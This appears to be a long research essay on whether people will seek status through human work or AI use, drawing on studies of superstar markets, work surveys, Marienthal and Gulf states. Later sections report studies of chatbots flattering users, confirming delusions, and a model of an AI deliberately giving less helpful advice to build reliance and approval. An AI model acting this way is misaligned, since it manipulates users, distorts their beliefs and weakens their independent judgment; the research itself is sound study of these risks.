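Chess is a clear case where people still pay for human performance after machines surpassed it. The 2024 world championship match between Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Sprinters also kept their audience after the invention of the car. Spectators want to see what a person can do and whether one person can beat another.

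That is good evidence for a lasting taste for human performance, but weaker evidence that buyers will use human work to gain rank. Most fans watch at home for little or nothing, and the players are the ones who gain rank.

Most of the money also goes to very few of them. The International Tennis Federation found that in 2013 the top 50 men, about 1% of those competing, won about 60% of the prize money. On average, men ranked below about 336th did not cover their expenses, even before paying a coach. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained this pattern in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). A broadcast lets one performer serve millions of people at little extra cost, so audiences have no reason to settle for someone slightly worse.

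In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas offers photography as a more hopeful precedent. After 1839, cameras took over the making of accurate likenesses, and many portrait painters lost their livelihoods. But painters turned to what cameras could not do, beginning with Impressionism, and Imas writes that more people now make a living as artists, broadly defined, than ever before. One reader replied that photography automated only representation, whereas AI also automates drafting, style and technical fluency. Skill would then no longer distinguish one artist from another, and recognition would become the scarce resource. Imas's example of what fans will pay for is a $6,500 ticket to see Taylor Swift, who already has that recognition.

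### Proving that a person did it

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, Veblen guessed that if a supposedly hand-wrought silver spoon turned out to be a clever machine-made imitation, its owner would value it 80 or 90% less, even though it would look the same and work just as well. Because the premium depends so heavily on buyers believing that a person made the item, sellers have a strong motive to lie about its origin.

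False claims of human origin also hurt honest makers. De Cooman (2023) argues in *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market* that buyers who cannot tell human from machine work will pay according to the chance that a piece is human-made. Suppose a human-made picture is worth $100 to a buyer and a machine-made one $20. If half the pictures on sale are human-made, buyers will pay $60 for one of uncertain origin. If only a tenth are, they will pay $28. A painter who needs $50 to make the work worthwhile will then stop selling, which leaves even fewer human-made pictures on the market.

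Proof of origin could prevent this, but a label saying "human" or "AI" would not fit the many works that involve both. McGurk and Khachaturov propose asking whether a person's judgment, attention or responsibility is part of what the customer is buying. An author who uses a spell checker would pass this test, but a doctor who signs an AI system's diagnosis without reading it would not.

Their proposal would require certificates to describe how the work was done as well as the finished product. An existing standard, Content Credentials, can attach a secure record of edits and AI use to a digital file, but it cannot show whether a person made the important decisions. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want certificates to specify whether someone was the author, a reviewer, the person legally responsible, or a participant in a relationship such as therapy. They also ask for portable certificates,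 limits on monitoring, and compulsory audits of any system that scores workers on how human they seem. They reject relying on AI-detection software because its accuracy is still disputed.

A certificate of human origin can still be false, since a novelist could copy out an AI system's chapter by hand and produce a convincing manuscript. Chess organizers, who face a similar problem, search players for devices and delay broadcasts so that helpers cannot send them moves. These measures are practical for a few dozen players in a hall, but an illustrator working at home would find them intrusive and expensive. Human origin is much easier to verify when the worker is in the room, as a nurse, waiter or violin teacher usually is.

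McGurk and Khachaturov expect rich buyers to rely at first on makers they know personally, and certification bodies to appear later as imitations improve. Until then, the premium for human-made work would go mainly to people with the right connections. Even once certification exists, migrants and workers in poorer countries might be unable to afford it, so the proposal would have workers help design the system.

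### How a toy became a status symbol

Status could also attach to objects that need hardly any human work. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with 50 agents, each a language model playing an invented resident of Los Angeles. For five days the agents bought food, gadgets, clothes and accessories. In one version they also went on first dates, where each agent read a description of something the other was wearing before they talked at length.

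Status goods such as designer handbags made up 35% of purchases with dates and 21% without them. The model's training data already associated Chanel and Rolex with prestige, so Cross and colleagues repeated the test with invented brands and got 29% and 18%. Some ordinary objects also became desirable. In one run, the price of a Beanie Baby, a cheap stuffed toy, rose from $9 to $200. Demand for another toy, the Labubu doll, rose by about 1.45% for each 1% increase in its price.

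That looks like the Veblen effect some economists predict for human services. But when Cross and colleagues prevented prices from rising, status goods increased to 48% of purchases. The agents wanted these goods because they had seen and discussed them, and high prices discouraged them from buying.

The experiment had no human participants. The agents had learned from human writing, which often describes people admiring one another's clothes, and may have been imitating it without wanting anything. People also pay unusual attention to appearance on a first date. The simulation is best read as an illustration of how a status symbol could arise by imitation. If real people behave similarly, either a handmade chair or a mass-produced toy could become a status symbol, and nothing in the process favors the object whose production employs more people.

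### What prices and spending could show

Over the next few years, researchers could learn a lot from markets where good machines compete directly with human providers. If families could get equally good tutoring from an AI system for almost nothing and still bought more hours from human tutors each year, that would support Imas's view, especially if middle-income families did so and ordinary tutors' earnings rose along with those of famous ones. Higher prices alone would be weak evidence, because they could mean that tutors had left the profession. Higher prices together with more hours sold would be a much better sign of growing demand.

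Trammell's view would gain support if the richest households saved a growing share of their income, or if they put more of their money into land, patents and sports teams and less into human services. A falling labor share alone would not settle the dispute, since Imas accepts that it may decline. Paintings by dead artists and commissions from living ones are both scarce and human-made, but only commissions give anyone work. If buyers spent a growing share of their money on the old paintings, a taste for human origin could survive without supporting much human employment.

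Experiments could separate the motives behind a purchase. Selling human-made pottery at randomly chosen prices would show whether a higher price ever attracts more buyers, as a true Veblen effect requires. *Valuing AI Art*, an experiment scheduled for June and July 2026, has participants bid up to £12 for artworks and for mugs printed with haiku. Some participants bid on work made by people, and others on work made by AI. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so participants do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Including mugs is useful because a premium for human origin could employ many more people if it extended to everyday objects. Repeating such auctions every year with the same kinds of goods would show whether the premium grows as AI work becomes more common or fades as buyers get used to it.

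## What people do when they do not need to work

A market for human work needs sellers as well as buyers. If capital or public money gave everyone a decent living, people could refuse jobs they now take for the pay, and those who wanted to outrank others would have to decide whether a job was still a good way to do so. Nobody has observed a whole economy in this position. The closest evidence comes from surveys about a guaranteed income, people who have stopped working, and a few social classes and communities that lived without ordinary jobs.

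### What workers say they would do

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs grouped those with jobs by what they rated as mattering most to them about work: pay and benefits, the work itself, the company of others, or "social status or recognition from others". Of the 6,224 workers who fitted one of these groups, 17% valued work mainly for status.

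Workers also said whether they would quit for a guaranteed income. The offers started at 60% of their salary and rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120%. In a separate question, workers said how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income.

| What workers valued most | Share of workers | Median income to quit, excluding those who refused every offer | Median including them | Refused even 120% | Would seek paid work or start a business |
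|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work itself | 33% | 80% | 90% | 23% | 46% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 70% | 80% | 14% | 39% |
| Company | 23% | 70% | 80% | 17% | 46% |
| Status | 17% | 60% | 70% | 17% | 55% |

The workers who cared most about status would therefore give up their jobs for the least money. Because 60% was the lowest offer, some of them might have accepted less. But among people who accepted an offer, Jacobs found that status-driven workers wanted only about two percentage points less than those who valued pay most, after adjusting for income, age, occupation and other characteristics.

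Jacobs suggests that status-driven workers would live on the income while they moved to a more prestigious job or started a business. This can explain only part of the result, because after similar adjustments 49% of them planned to keep doing paid work, hardly more than the 47% among those who valued company or the work itself. Status-driven workers were also more confident than others that they could find an equally good job, so they assumed an economy that still has good jobs. If labor were redundant, a junior manager who took the income could not use it to look for a better position, and might keep the old one or seek admiration elsewhere.

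The 17% figure also does not measure how many people care about rank. Someone who wants a high salary to impress the neighbors would probably count as valuing pay. About a third of the classified workers gave their top rating to more than one motive, and Jacobs assigned each of them to whichever of those motives received the fewest top ratings. The figure was 10% in Britain and 11% in the United States, but 22% in Denmark and 27% in India, where the online sample consisted largely of graduates. Danes were also half as likely as Americans to value pay most. Perhaps people think more about status when a welfare state makes them worry less about money, but a comparison of four countries cannot separate this from other differences between them.

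### What the offer leaves out

Across the whole workforce, about 75% would quit for their full salary, while 20% would stay even if offered 120%. Low-paid workers were about as likely to stay as high-paid ones. In Jacobs's model, the smallest income that would persuade someone to quit is

*T* = *M* + (*W* − *N*)/α,

where *M* is the person's salary, *W* is the value of everything else the job provides, *N* is the value of everything besides income in life without the job, and α is how much the person values one more unit of money. Suppose that the salary is 100 and α is 1. Someone who gets 20 from the job in respect, company and purpose, but would get only 5 from life outside it, needs 115 to quit.

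Under the model, a person who works only for money would want about 100. Yet half of the workers who valued pay most would accept 80 or less, which suggests that they value free time highly.

*N* also depends on what other people do. Someone who stays at home while everyone else works may lose respect and have no friends free during the day. If nobody had a job, these problems might not arise. The workers in the survey were deciding whether to leave their own jobs, presumably while most other people kept theirs, so their answers are a poor guide to how much they would miss work if it ended for everyone.

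Nobody had to act on these answers either, and people who actually receive a large sum seem much keener to work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by researchers at Google DeepMind (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), reports that 85% to 89% of lottery winners kept working in several American and Swedish studies. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one American study. Winners often took unpaid leave or shorter hours instead of quitting.

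The two results do not necessarily conflict. Lottery winners who keep working receive a salary on top of their prize, whereas the workers in Jacobs's survey had to give up their salary to get the guaranteed income. At an offer of 100%, they would have earned nothing extra by staying. A public income that people could keep while working would be more like a lottery prize. But if wages had fallen close to zero, people would again gain little money from a job, and those who kept working would do so mainly for other reasons.

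### Political reactions to AI

Jacobs expected people who value work for more than its pay to react more strongly to the threat of losing it. At first the results seemed to show the opposite. Workers who valued pay most were the most worried about AI's effect on their country's politics, and status-driven workers were the least worried. In all four groups, people who thought AI was likely to replace their job were less pessimistic about its political effects than those who felt their job was safe.

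This is partly because many of these people did not expect their industry to suffer. Among status-driven workers who thought AI would replace their job, 54% expected it to be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who valued pay most. Jacobs found that in every group, people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics, and the difference was larger among those who valued work for status, company or its own sake. In Britain, status-driven workers who expected such damage were also more likely to say that the political and economic system was rigged.

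This fits earlier research that connects lost status with hostility to the establishment, but the evidence is weak. People who are gloomy about AI may give gloomy answers to every question about it, and people who already distrust the system may expect the worst from AI. Jacobs found no significant link in any of the four groups between expecting AI to replace one's job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party.

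### Why some people do well without a job

Retired people are often content without jobs, while unemployed people are often miserable. To find out why, Chan and colleagues compared research on both groups, as well as on lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. They concluded that well-being without work depends on whether people chose to leave work, whether they find elsewhere what work provides, and how their society treats people without jobs.

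The evidence on choice is strongest among retirees, since 20% to 30% of them feel they were forced to stop working. Those who retired voluntarily report better physical and mental health, even when researchers adjust for earlier health and income. In one study that followed people through retirement, well-being hardly changed for about 70%, fell and then recovered for about 25%, and improved for about 5%. The study included only people who lived for roughly eight more years, so it may overstate how well retirees fare. Mothers who stay at home show a similar pattern. In one study, those who wanted a job were worse adjusted than mothers who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

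Losing a job involuntarily can increase the risk of death. Workers who lost their jobs when Danish workplaces closed were 79% more likely to die that year and still 11% more likely 20 years later, despite Denmark's generous welfare system. Choice may not explain the whole difference between people who lose their jobs and people who choose to retire, since the retirees may have had something better to do. But most workers would have no choice about becoming redundant, even if they had a comfortable income.

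The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job provides five things besides money: a structure for the day, contact with people, status and identity, regular activity, and a purpose shared with others. Researchers who tested this among unemployed Australians found that financial strain best predicted how the participants felt. Status, structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not.

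Other activities can provide some of these benefits without taking much time. Older people who volunteer for as little as one hour a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied, and volunteering for more than two hours adds little. Healthy, sociable people may be more likely to volunteer, which could explain part of the difference. There is also evidence that government-created jobs help. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men during the Great Depression, added about a year to participants' lives and 4.6% to their lifetime earnings.

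The most direct evidence that other people's opinions matter comes from people who go from unemployment straight into retirement, because they still have no work but others no longer expect them to have any. In a German study, they became considerably more satisfied with life, although their income and daily routine barely changed. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23% when people reached early retirement age.

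Public support also affects how much losing a job harms people. When workplaces closed, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Different attitudes to work might explain part of the gap, but comparisons within the United States show that more generous unemployment benefits reduce the effect of job loss on suicide risk. An income would therefore prevent some of the harm of redundancy, though it would help less if a person's neighbors still thought that a respectable adult should have a job.

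### Leisure classes and aristocracies

In some societies, having a job has lowered a person's rank. A law in ancient Thebes barred people from office unless they had kept out of trade for ten years (Susskind, 2023, *Work and meaning in the age of AI*). Before the Revolution, a French nobleman who went into trade could lose his noble status.

Veblen described a leisure class whose members showed their wealth by doing nothing useful. Since other people could not watch a gentleman all day, he needed lasting evidence of his idleness, such as elaborate manners or a knowledge of dead languages, which took years of free time to acquire. Veblen repeated a story about Polynesian chiefs who preferred to starve rather than feed themselves with their own hands. But the leisure class kept government, war, religious office and sport for itself, so its members still had important positions to compete for.

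European aristocrats ranked themselves by birth, title, land, office and royal favor. At Versailles, courtiers valued the honor of holding a candle while Louis XIV prepared for bed. Historians disagree about how much power the French nobility had lost by then. British aristocrats kept substantial power for longer, and the House of Lords could veto legislation until 1911.

These people show that competition for rank continues even when people do not need to work. But they had power because they owned the land, commanded soldiers and held offices, and workers replaced by machines would not have that power. These people are therefore a better guide to how the owners of AI might behave than to how the replaced workers might.

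Their idleness also impressed people because most others had to work. If machines freed everyone from work, idleness would confer no more status than the free sneakers in Alfano and Maffettone's thought experiment. The accomplishments that took years to learn might still impress people, because talent and patience would remain scarce.

### Citizens of the oil states

The Gulf monarchies are rentier states, meaning their governments get most of their income from a resource such as oil and need little tax from their citizens. They have shared some of this income by giving citizens jobs. In 2001 most of them employed over 60% of working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%, according to Chan and colleagues. The work was secure, well paid and fairly light. Many young people preferred to stay unemployed until a public job opened up rather than take a private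 one. Across Arab countries, public employees say they are happier than private ones.

A government post therefore brought comfort and standing, as did citizenship and a well-connected family. Political power mostly stayed with the ruling families. The state controlled the oil money, so citizens could not use it as aristocrats had used their land. After the oil price fell in 2014, some governments cut subsidies for necessities, and often responded to public opposition by restricting civic life and increasing repression. As in Drago and Laine's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, citizens' comfort depended on what their rulers chose to do with the money.

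The Gulf is an easier case than full automation would be, for two reasons. Its governments have relied on citizens to fill many of their offices. Foreign workers, who have fewer rights, also do much of the labor that citizens avoid, so even a citizen of modest standing has many people below them. Machines could do the foreign workers' labor, but owning more machines than one needs would not raise a citizen above others who owned just as many.

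### An unemployed village

*An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reports that after the textile factory closed in Marienthal, a village in Lower Austria, all but 80 of its 1,500 people were without work. The factory had been the center of social life, and people had earned respect there and in politics, the theater club and sport.

Some people kept the respect of others after losing their jobs. In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel describe a former head of the works council who remained popular and busy because everyone came to him for advice. Another man had been proud of his ability and sure he would never lose his job. After he lost it, he sent 130 applications, received no replies, and in the end hardly left the house.

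The villagers could still vote, and over 90% of them did, as the law required. But they withdrew from most other political activity, although their organizations were still open to them. Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members and a gymnastics club with German nationalist leanings lost half, despite charging the unemployed almost nothing. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49%, even though it had stopped charging for them.

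Rivalry between the political parties became calmer, which Jahoda and colleagues thought might be because everyone was in the same position. Personal malice seemed to replace it. Anonymous accusations that neighbors were working while drawing unemployment relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of the 28 were false. Jahoda and colleagues could not tell whether hostility had risen overall, and they also saw people feed their neighbors' children.

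The village's poverty makes it hard to know how much of this was due to the loss of work. Half of all suppers were just coffee and a little bread. People who still made plans had an average income of 34 schillings a month each, while those who had given up had 23. The Christmas presents that Marienthal schoolchildren wished for would have cost 1.50 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings for children from nearby villages with less unemployment. People seemed to adapt by wanting less, whereas Veblen expected people with plenty to compete endlessly.

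More recently, unemployed people in Marienthal took part in a trial of guaranteed jobs. Kasy and Lehner (2022), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, found that people who were due to join the program later already reported greater well-being, higher status and more social inclusion than ineligible people in other towns. They had not started work, so the work cannot have caused this. The promise of a recognized place in the community may have helped, but so may the prospect of a wage.

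### Losing work alone or together

The people of Marienthal became apathetic even though nearly all their neighbors were out of work too, so sharing the loss did not fully protect them. It may still have spared them some shame. In a British study that Chan and colleagues describe, unemployment harmed people's well-being less when their partner, the other adults in their household, or people of the same sex in their region were also unemployed, even though jobs are harder to find where many people are looking for them. But after Danish workplaces closed, deaths among those who lost their jobs rose more where local unemployment was high. Sharing the loss may therefore hurt people's pride less but harm their health more.

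The work of housewives in the mid-twentieth century became less necessary while their families grew richer. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, describes how washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the hard labor from running a home. At first women gained little free time, because people began to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965 American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week. Competition between households might help explain this, although Stevenson does not test that idea.

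Many of these women felt that their constant activity no longer had a purpose. By the end of the century, 60% of American women were in the labor force, up from less than a third. These women had lost necessary work as a group, but their husbands still had jobs, and paid work still brought money and respect. After full automation, people who felt the same way would not be able to turn to paid work.

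Susskind warns that findings from societies organized around work may not apply to one where most adults don't work, because people might find meaning in whatever they did instead. That is a good reason to be cautious about both hopeful and gloomy predictions. It also means that more studies of ordinary unemployment would not resolve the question.

In 1932, Lazarsfeld saw part of what was missing and proposed studying places where unemployed people lived among others who still had jobs. A modern experiment could offer people a comfortable income for many years if they gave up paid work, making the offer to 10% of adults in some randomly chosen towns and 90% in others. Everyone who accepted would have the same money and free time. If their well-being fell by 1 point in the 10% towns and by 0.2 points in the 90% towns, being one of the few without a job would account for 0.8 points of the fall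 in the 10% towns. The organizers would have to bring in nurses, bus drivers and shop workers from elsewhere, because otherwise the towns where most people quit would also become worse places to live. They should also record voting and club membership, because political calm in Marienthal coincided with withdrawal from politics.

A cheaper first step would be to repeat Jacobs's survey with two versions of the offer. Half of the workers would imagine that they alone received the income, and the other half that everyone in their country stopped working and received it too. If status-driven workers asked for much more in the first version, that would suggest they feared falling behind people who still had jobs. If they asked for more in the second, they might be counting on the chance to find a better job.

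## Whether people hand decisions to AI to keep up with others

In the game with Ann and Ben, both delegate their decisions to AI because rank matters more to them than control. The game shows that rivalry could make people dependent on AI, but not that it does. To show that, a study would have to find people giving up decisions they would rather keep, and doing so because others had given up theirs. Researchers have studied how often people let AI make personal decisions and, separately, whether people want AI more when others use it.

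### What people hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify and summarize the conversations. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might come to believe, after talking to a chatbot, that the forest is only scrubland. They might give in to an argument about jobs although they care more about wildlife, or submit a comment written by the chatbot that does not express their view.

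Delegating a decision is not disempowering in itself. Drivers who rely on GPS may lose the ability to navigate by the stars, but they still get where they want to go. Patients usually benefit from deferring to doctors. Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that go against a person's own values. Disempowerment in this sense differs from voluntary dependence, because someone could be unable to manage without AI and still live exactly as they wished.

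Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them.

| Form | A severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
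| Inauthentic value judgments | The user relies on the AI for moral judgment | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions against one's values | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

At these rates, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have a severe potential to give the user false beliefs. The last column probably understates the harm, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

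The study did not ask users why they wanted help, but the topics of their conversations give some indication. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. If competition at work were the main cause, one might expect software development to have the higher rate. But this is weak evidence, because the definition of disempowerment excludes purely technical delegation, and people also compete in courtship.

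Sharma and colleagues also summarized 3,850 conversations in which users seemed at least moderately dependent on Claude. Some of these users asked whether they should shower or eat first. About a quarter had nobody else to turn to, or had rejected the people they did have. Their dependence seems to come more from distress than from ambition.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they had not noticed that the beliefs were false. The potential for disempowerment also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues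 could not tell whether this was because the AI had changed, users had changed, or different people were leaving ratings.

They connect their findings to gradual disempowerment through competition between workers. They argue that, before AI agents replace people, people working with AI will probably outcompete people working alone. If what people produce with AI does not reflect their own values, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. The conversations do not test this argument. It also does not depend on status, because workers might use AI only to keep their jobs.

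### How advice can build reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to explain how an AI that can only give advice might gain control over what a person does. In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. The share of the time they follow it is ε, which changes from one round to the next:

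ε in the next round = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, this person cannot reconstruct the route without the assistant.

The AI in the model tries to earn as much approval as it can. It can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The less helpful answer lowers approval at first but raises it later, because people who rely on the AI question it less.

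In Oberman's numerical example, a reliance-building answer reduces the AI's approval by 0.1 units in the current round. If the user starts out fully independent, the answer also raises the user's reliance, ε, by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before, so the extra approval totals 0.097 over 14 later rounds and 0.102 over 15. Building reliance therefore lowers the AI's total approval if the relationship starts afresh after 15 rounds, but raises it if the relationship lasts for 16. With no limit on the number of rounds, and if reliance never faded, the AI would keep building it until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time.

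An AI that is harmless in short relationships can thus be harmful in long ones, so a single check at launch cannot show how much influence it will gain. Frequent fresh starts remove the incentive to build reliance, and a firm cap on ε would limit how much control people could lose in future. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice people have already followed.

Oberman assumes that people's goals stay the same and that nobody uses advice to form a better plan of their own. The model also leaves out that people lose skills they don't use, which could make dependence worse. Its numbers are illustrative rather than estimates from real users.

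Another assumption is that reliance raises approval, but the evidence from Sharma and colleagues is mixed. The thumbs-up ratings support it. But they also tested a preference model, an AI model that developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. On 360 invented prompts, selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

Oberman's model does not include rivals, but a simple extension shows how they could matter. If the AI keeps building reliance at the same rate, ε settles at η/(η + δ). When η and δ are both 0.01, the person ends up following the advice half of the time. If people stop taking breaks from AI because their rivals never take any, and δ falls to 0.0025 as a result, they end up following the advice 80% of the time, even though the AI behaves the same way. Experiments would need to test whether rivalry has this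 effect.

### Parents who fear their children will fall behind

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, tested whether people want AI more when others use it. In their main experiment, 993 American parents of teenagers stated the most they would pay for a three-month subscription, normally $60, to an advanced AI system for their child's education. Each parent gave four prices, one each for if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One in every 100 parents received either the subscription or money, depending on their answers, which gave all the parents a reason to answer honestly.

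Parents offered more when more teenagers used AI, just as participants in the decal experiment spent more when their peers did. The average price parents offered rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of teenagers using AI. It was about $11, or over 60%, higher when 80% of teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

About half of the parents also read about a study in which unrestricted use of AI lowered high school students' scores by nearly 20% on a later quantitative reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on reasoning but would pay about as much for it as the others. Yet 57% of them would have preferred that no students use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. These parents are in much the same position as Ann and Ben. When researchers asked parents why they let their children use AI despite preferring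 a ban, about 20% said that children without it would fall behind, which was the most common kind of reason.

Parents might also pay more for a popular product because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran another experiment in which they told some parents that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. The two groups rated AI's quality similarly and were about equally likely to support a ban.

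Each parent in the main experiment considered all four situations together, which may have prompted parents to name rising prices. Bursztyn and colleagues respond that support for a ban did not depend on how many teenagers used AI, as it might have if parents were trying to please the researchers. But each parent asked about a ban considered only one level of use, so the comparison does not rule out prompting in the main experiment.

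The study does not separate wanting AI for status from wanting it because it is useful either. When most of a class uses AI, a student without it may get lower grades and miss a university place, even if nobody in the family cares what others think of them. Parents were also buying a tool for their children rather than giving up control of their own decisions. The experiment is good evidence that people want AI more when others have it, but it does not show that they want it for status or that using it makes them dependent.

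### Students, workers and companies

Programming students interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) had mixed motives for using AI. Several felt that their own work was worth less because classmates could have done it with AI, and some felt drawn to do as their classmates did. Others used AI mainly to reach their existing goals faster or to avoid the frustration of being stuck.

*Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?* (2026) found that students expected an AI study assistant to give its users an advantage, and felt pressure to adopt one to avoid falling behind. Many of the computing students in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) felt they had to learn AI skills to be employable, and some hoped these skills would help them stand out. Two felt no extra pressure. Learning to use AI is different from letting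 it make decisions, and may even help people keep control.

Convenience, rather than rivalry, could explain much of this use. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed an elite college and found that most students and instructors thought AI reduced mental effort on every task covered. None of these studies separates concern for rank from AI's usefulness as reasons for using it.

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that companies and countries also adopt AI for fear of falling behind. A company might build data centers because its competitors are building them, even if it expects to lose money on them. This is a conjecture, since their experiments involved only parents.

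### Esteem from a machine

People might also turn to AI to feel admired. A chatbot's praise cannot give anyone status, but it might partly satisfy the desire for it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 391 people discuss a personal problem with either a neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one, which agreed with them and supported their views. People rated the sycophantic chatbot much higher (by 0.73 standard deviations) for making them feel validated and recognizing their strengths. The researchers also had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

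The evidence that flattery makes people think they outrank others is less clear. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. But when Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, users of a sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person than users of a neutral one did. The effect may fade or depend on the topic. The brief conversations were about political issues such as gun control and abortion (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*), whereas participants in the three-week study talked about their own lives.

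Some chatbots even tell users that other people admire them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found such claims in 3.6% of the chatbots' messages, and claims that the user or their ideas had great significance in 37.5%. One chatbot predicted that a user would give interviews and attract recruiters. A person who believed this would have the kind of false belief about their status that worries Sharma and colleagues. These logs come from people whose conversations had become delusional, so the figures do not apply to ordinary users.

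*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions and found that many users considered flattery from AI irritating rather than harmful. Only about 0.26% worried that it inflated people's sense of their own importance. However, people who believed the flattery would have had no reason to complain about it.

### Calmer rivals or more dependent users

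Praise from a chatbot could in principle make people compete less for status. In the earlier study of luxury brands and credit cards, people who had just described something they were proud of were willing to pay less for luxury clothing. But the experiments on sycophancy did not measure how much participants would give up for rank, so they don't show whether chatbot praise has a similar effect.

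There is more evidence that flattery could deepen dependence. By the end of the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with others.

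Evidence on how AI flattery affects conflict is mixed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In a related test by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

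Many young people already use AI for companionship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but the survey cannot show whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier. In most countries, young people were most likely to rate their AI companionship as medium in quality. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has evidently not replaced friends for most of them.

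Everyday use of AI may affect people's social lives more than they realize. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also saw more people in person, and some asked others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

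Asking a chatbot instead of a person could affect status, although Zhao and colleagues did not study this. People earn respect partly by being useful to others, so someone who takes a question to a chatbot may deprive a colleague or friend of a chance to earn some. If that happened often enough, people would have fewer ways to earn one another's esteem and more reason to seek it from AI. They might then compete less, but only because they cared less about one another's opinions.

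### An experiment to separate rank from convenience

Researchers could test why people delegate decisions to AI by having them run small simulated businesses for eight weeks in groups of four. Each week, participants would either spend an hour making their own decisions or let an AI system decide. Their pay would depend only on their own profits, so they would earn nothing extra for outranking the others. Everyone would know the AI's usual results in advance, so they would not learn about its quality from a rival's choice to use it.

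The researchers would randomly vary three things. Some participants would see a weekly ranking with names, while others would see only their own results. Some would know that all three rivals used AI, and others would know that none did. Finally, delegating would free the hour for some participants, while the rest would have to spend it on a dull task.

If convenience were the main motive, far fewer people would delegate decisions to AI when it saved no time, and the ranking would make little difference. Suppose that, among people who saved no time and whose rivals all used AI, 20% delegated without a ranking and 35% with one. Concern for rank would then account for the 15-percentage-point difference. If people delegated more when their rivals did, even without a ranking, they might be copying their rivals.

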